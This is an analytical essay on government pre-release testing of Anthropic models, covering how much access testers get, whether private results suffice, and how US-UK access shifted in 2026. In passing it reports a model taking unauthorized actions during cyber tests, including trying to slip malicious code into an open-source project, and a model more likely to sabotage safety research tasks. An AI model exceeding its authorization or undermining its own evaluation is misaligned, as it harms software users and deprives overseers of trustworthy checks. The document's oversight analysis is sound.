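Commentators on AI safety praised the card for the tests Anthropic had run itself. In a long review, one commentator called the safety work world-class and hoped other companies would copy Anthropic's practice of testing six snapshots and reporting the worst score. The forum post from release day was also positive about the evaluations, noting that Anthropic had tested the model during development as well as at the end. In a reply, one reader welcomed the numerical limits for the bioweapons tests but wondered why Anthropic had left them out of the RSP.

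Neither post seems to discuss section 7.4. The long review quotes Anthropic's remarks about outside red-teaming and consultation with experts, but doesn't address who these people were or what they found. This is understandable, since Anthropic's own tests came with scores and thresholds and the government tests did not. METR, which received the capabilities report for feedback, does not appear to have commented on it publicly.

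Judgments of government testing therefore come from debates about the general practice or reviews of other Claude models, and they apply to Claude 3.7 Sonnet only by analogy.

### Whether testers get enough access

A government tester can miss a dangerous ability if the company gives it too little access. Zach Stein-Perlman, who followed AI companies' safety practices, made this argument in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a short 2024 post about that model's release. He thought UK AISI had received only "maximally shallow access". Users have much more time than a tester in that position and can try methods developed after the test, so they might eventually draw out an ability the tester missed.

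Stein-Perlman gave two reasons for thinking the access was shallow. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.5 Sonnet described its techniques for preventing refusals as internal, which suggested that UK AISI did not have them. Anthropic also hadn't mentioned deeper access, and he assumed that it "would have said" if it had given any. He contrasted this with Google DeepMind, which had let outside groups turn its safety filters down or off.

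Anthropic later publicized deeper access. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, which it published in September 2025, describes a year of work with both institutes. Anthropic gave them versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, including helpful-only versions, along with internal documents on how the safeguards worked and direct access to its classifiers' scores. Both institutes tested several versions of these classifiers before release, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the teams were in touch daily at critical stages.

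This supports Stein-Perlman's assumption that Anthropic likes to take credit for giving testers deep access. But Anthropic did so in a general account, more than six months after it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That one model's card doesn't mention deep access is therefore weak evidence that testers lacked it for that model.

His conclusion about Claude 3.5 Sonnet is still plausible. Anthropic writes that the collaboration "began as initial consultations" and deepened over the previous year. UK AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before that year began, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about halfway through it. Anthropic does not say what access the institutes had by that release. Most of its account concerns safeguards, whereas section 7.4 describes tests of capabilities.

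Anthropic found that deeper access helped government testers find more sophisticated weaknesses, which supports the critics' main premise. Companies still have reasons to limit access. A model without safeguards would be dangerous if it leaked, and outside testers need technical support from staff who are busy preparing a release. A developer can also argue that its own researchers know the model best and can better draw out its abilities.

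The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared companies' outside testing in a late-2025 edition of its AI Safety Index. The institute took its criteria from the EU's AI Code of Practice, whose signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The code exempts models already shown to be comparably safe, and companies that can't secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts. Evaluators must have adequate information, time, resources and access, which can include access to the version of the model with the fewest safety measures.

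The index judged Anthropic on a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It found that UK AISI had tested an early snapshot for signs of misalignment, such as attempts at self-preservation or awareness of being tested. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had tested a pre-deployment snapshot for similar problems. Both sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings, and the company compared these with its own results for the snapshots and the final versions. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet card mentions no such comparison for the government tests.

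The table shows what the index records about government testers and access at five companies. The index records no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud.

| Company and model | Government-linked testers named | Deepest access recorded | Longest access before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | Early snapshot; API without data retention | Not given |
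| OpenAI, GPT-5 | CAISI and UK AISI | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Over 2 weeks, up to 3 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | API with safety filters off | Over 3 weeks, up to 5 |
| xAI, Grok-4 | None | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Over 5 weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A body under a Chinese ministry | Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Not given |

The entries are not fully comparable because those for Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai draw on the companies' survey answers, while Anthropic's cites its public Transparency Hub. Only weeks before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had described giving the institutes unprotected models, so its sparse entry may reflect what it disclosed for that model more than what it allowed.

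By 2026, government testers commonly had deep access to models. According to NIST's May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" gave the American centre models with reduced or removed safeguards. UK AISI had similar access to Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic restricted to selected organizations because of its abilities in cybersecurity and biology. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the institute tested the model on cyber tasks with internet access and without the provider's cyber safeguards.

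Those tests produced 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of those actions. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but a person rejected it and investigators found no real-world harm. UK AISI noted that its setup did not reflect commercial use. In response to the results, Anthropic acknowledged failures in both its security controls and the model's behaviour, paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its monitoring.

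The criticism that testers had only shallow access is therefore much weaker against the best of the later tests than against the first one in 2024. It could still be right about the testing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came in between.

### Whether private results are enough

Even a thorough test gives the public little assurance if its results stay private. Readers of section 7.4 have to trust that the institutes' tests were demanding and that Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in releasing the model, weighed the findings fairly.

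There are good reasons to keep some findings private. Details about weapons could help someone build one, and a government can act on a result without publishing it. NIST says the American agreements let specialists from across government take part in the evaluations and give feedback through a national security task force. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

A company can also act on test results that outsiders never see. Anthropic reports that government testers found weaknesses in its safeguards before and after deployment, and that one discovery led it to restructure the safeguards rather than fix a single fault. Publishing that weakness before Anthropic had dealt with it could have helped attackers. Outsiders know about the improvement only because Anthropic chose to describe it.

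None of this requires hiding whether a tester was worried or agreed with the company's conclusion, and later releases show that some disclosure is possible. Anthropic's 2026 card for Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a version for general use, includes findings from UK AISI. For example, UK AISI found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to test and evaluate its behaviour.

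*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian research institute Simula, cites that finding and argues that the card put it and other safety regressions beneath a reassuring headline. The researchers also found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because they depended on private methods, large computing budgets or configurations unavailable to the public. They noted similar problems at OpenAI and Google, and found that Anthropic provided more information than either on comparisons with rival models.

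A published government result gives outsiders evidence from someone other than the developer, which they can compare with the developer's conclusions. But outsiders usually can't repeat the government's test or the developer's, so the problem of reproducibility remains.

Companies also have some control over what testers publish. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's outside evaluators can publish independently after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted their work. Anthropic also supplied its own summary of their main findings. Review before publication can keep dangerous information from the public, but it also lets the company remove embarrassing material. OpenAI allows evaluators to publish without its approval if they test the released model, though it decides what goes into its own system cards.

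Security is only one of the reasons Anthropic gives for withholding information. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, a December 2025 assessment by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, relies heavily on the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It awards a point for each indicator on which a company discloses enough. Anthropic earned three points on the 18 indicators about training data, for describing how it acquires data, naming its web crawler and telling users when it trains on their data. For many of the others, it cited proprietary information or competition. These scores cover a different subject and later models, so they aren't direct evidence about the government tests, but they are a reason not to assume that every omission from a card is for security.

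Governments can withhold results too. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, from November 2026, says the American centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on AI systems were no longer public. In August the White House also finalized a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Private testing can still inform officials under these conditions, but the public cannot judge the tests or the rules behind them.

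### Access that can be withdrawn

Critics of voluntary testing also point out that a company can stop cooperating at any time. But voluntary agreements did not need legislation to take effect, and the access they provided deepened over time. The American arrangement had also survived a change of president by the time Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though events in 2026 tested it further.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI, the renamed US AISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. NIST says CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. It also says CAISI had renegotiated its "previously announced partnerships" to reflect the administration's AI Action Plan and instructions from the commerce secretary.

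The announcement does not name the companies in those earlier partnerships. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* takes them to be the three new signatories, but Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* identifies them as OpenAI and Anthropic. The second reading fits the memorandums that NIST announced in August 2024. The revised terms with Anthropic do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether they changed which version of a model CAISI gets, how long it has the model, or its right to publish.

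Voluntary testing proved fairly durable in the United States. Anthropic kept its arrangement with CAISI during a serious dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk in March after it refused to relax limits on the use of its models in autonomous weapons. Tom's Hardware also reports that CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher Collin Burns, lost the job after four days, and that White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic.

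British access was less secure. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that similar American organizations got access. It also describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, which can be true only of the period since June 2024.

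Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving the institute out. Its launch announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The company added that it was working with the American government to expand access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged in a letter that the institute lacked access. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the institute wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had the model. The Cabinet Office told IT Pro that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", and pointed out that the institute had done pre-release testing of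 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before.

The limit to American organizations does not fully explain the decision. Ticong notes that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organizations after a government review, and UK AISI had still been allowed to test it. Politico later reported, on 24 September, that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give UK AISI new models until the American government had tested them. Stan reports that a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day.

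A senior American official told Politico that the policy applied "because they're American companies" and was meant to secure American systems before models were shared with partners. Anthropic declined to comment. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treats the news as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. However, Politico described a request to delay access until American tests were complete, not to refuse it altogether. The same policy probably lay behind the Mythos 5.1 decision, but neither Anthropic nor the White House has confirmed this.

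Even a delay matters if it lasts beyond release, because testers can no longer influence safeguards before people use the model. UK AISI also missed the chance to check an important claim about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reported that severely harmful actions had fallen from roughly 80 per cent of simulation runs with Mythos 5 to about 30 per cent with Mythos 5.1, but warned that the test did not predict real-world behaviour. UK AISI was well placed to examine the improvement because it had recently documented unauthorized actions by Mythos 5.

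Britain regained access in October. On the 12th, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that UK AISI would be able to test leading models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of the American policy. The Indian Express reports that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan said the institute was already evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all, so his announcement doesn't establish that the institute had received Mythos 5.1 or another unreleased Anthropic model.

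Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The critics were right that access could disappear, but they had mostly worried about companies changing their minds. Here the pressure apparently came from a foreign government, and a British law might not have preserved access. Britain could require Anthropic to submit a model before selling it there, but if the US government forbade the company to share the model, Anthropic would probably have to delay or cancel the British release.

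The American centre's position was also changing. On the day of Narayan's speech, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Cairncross's office had reportedly asked companies to hold models back from Britain.

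By 8 November, AP was reporting that the centre had no permanent leader. Its budget, still $10 million a year, was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The reports do not suggest that Anthropic had stopped giving the centre models, but they do not show how independently the centre could test them.
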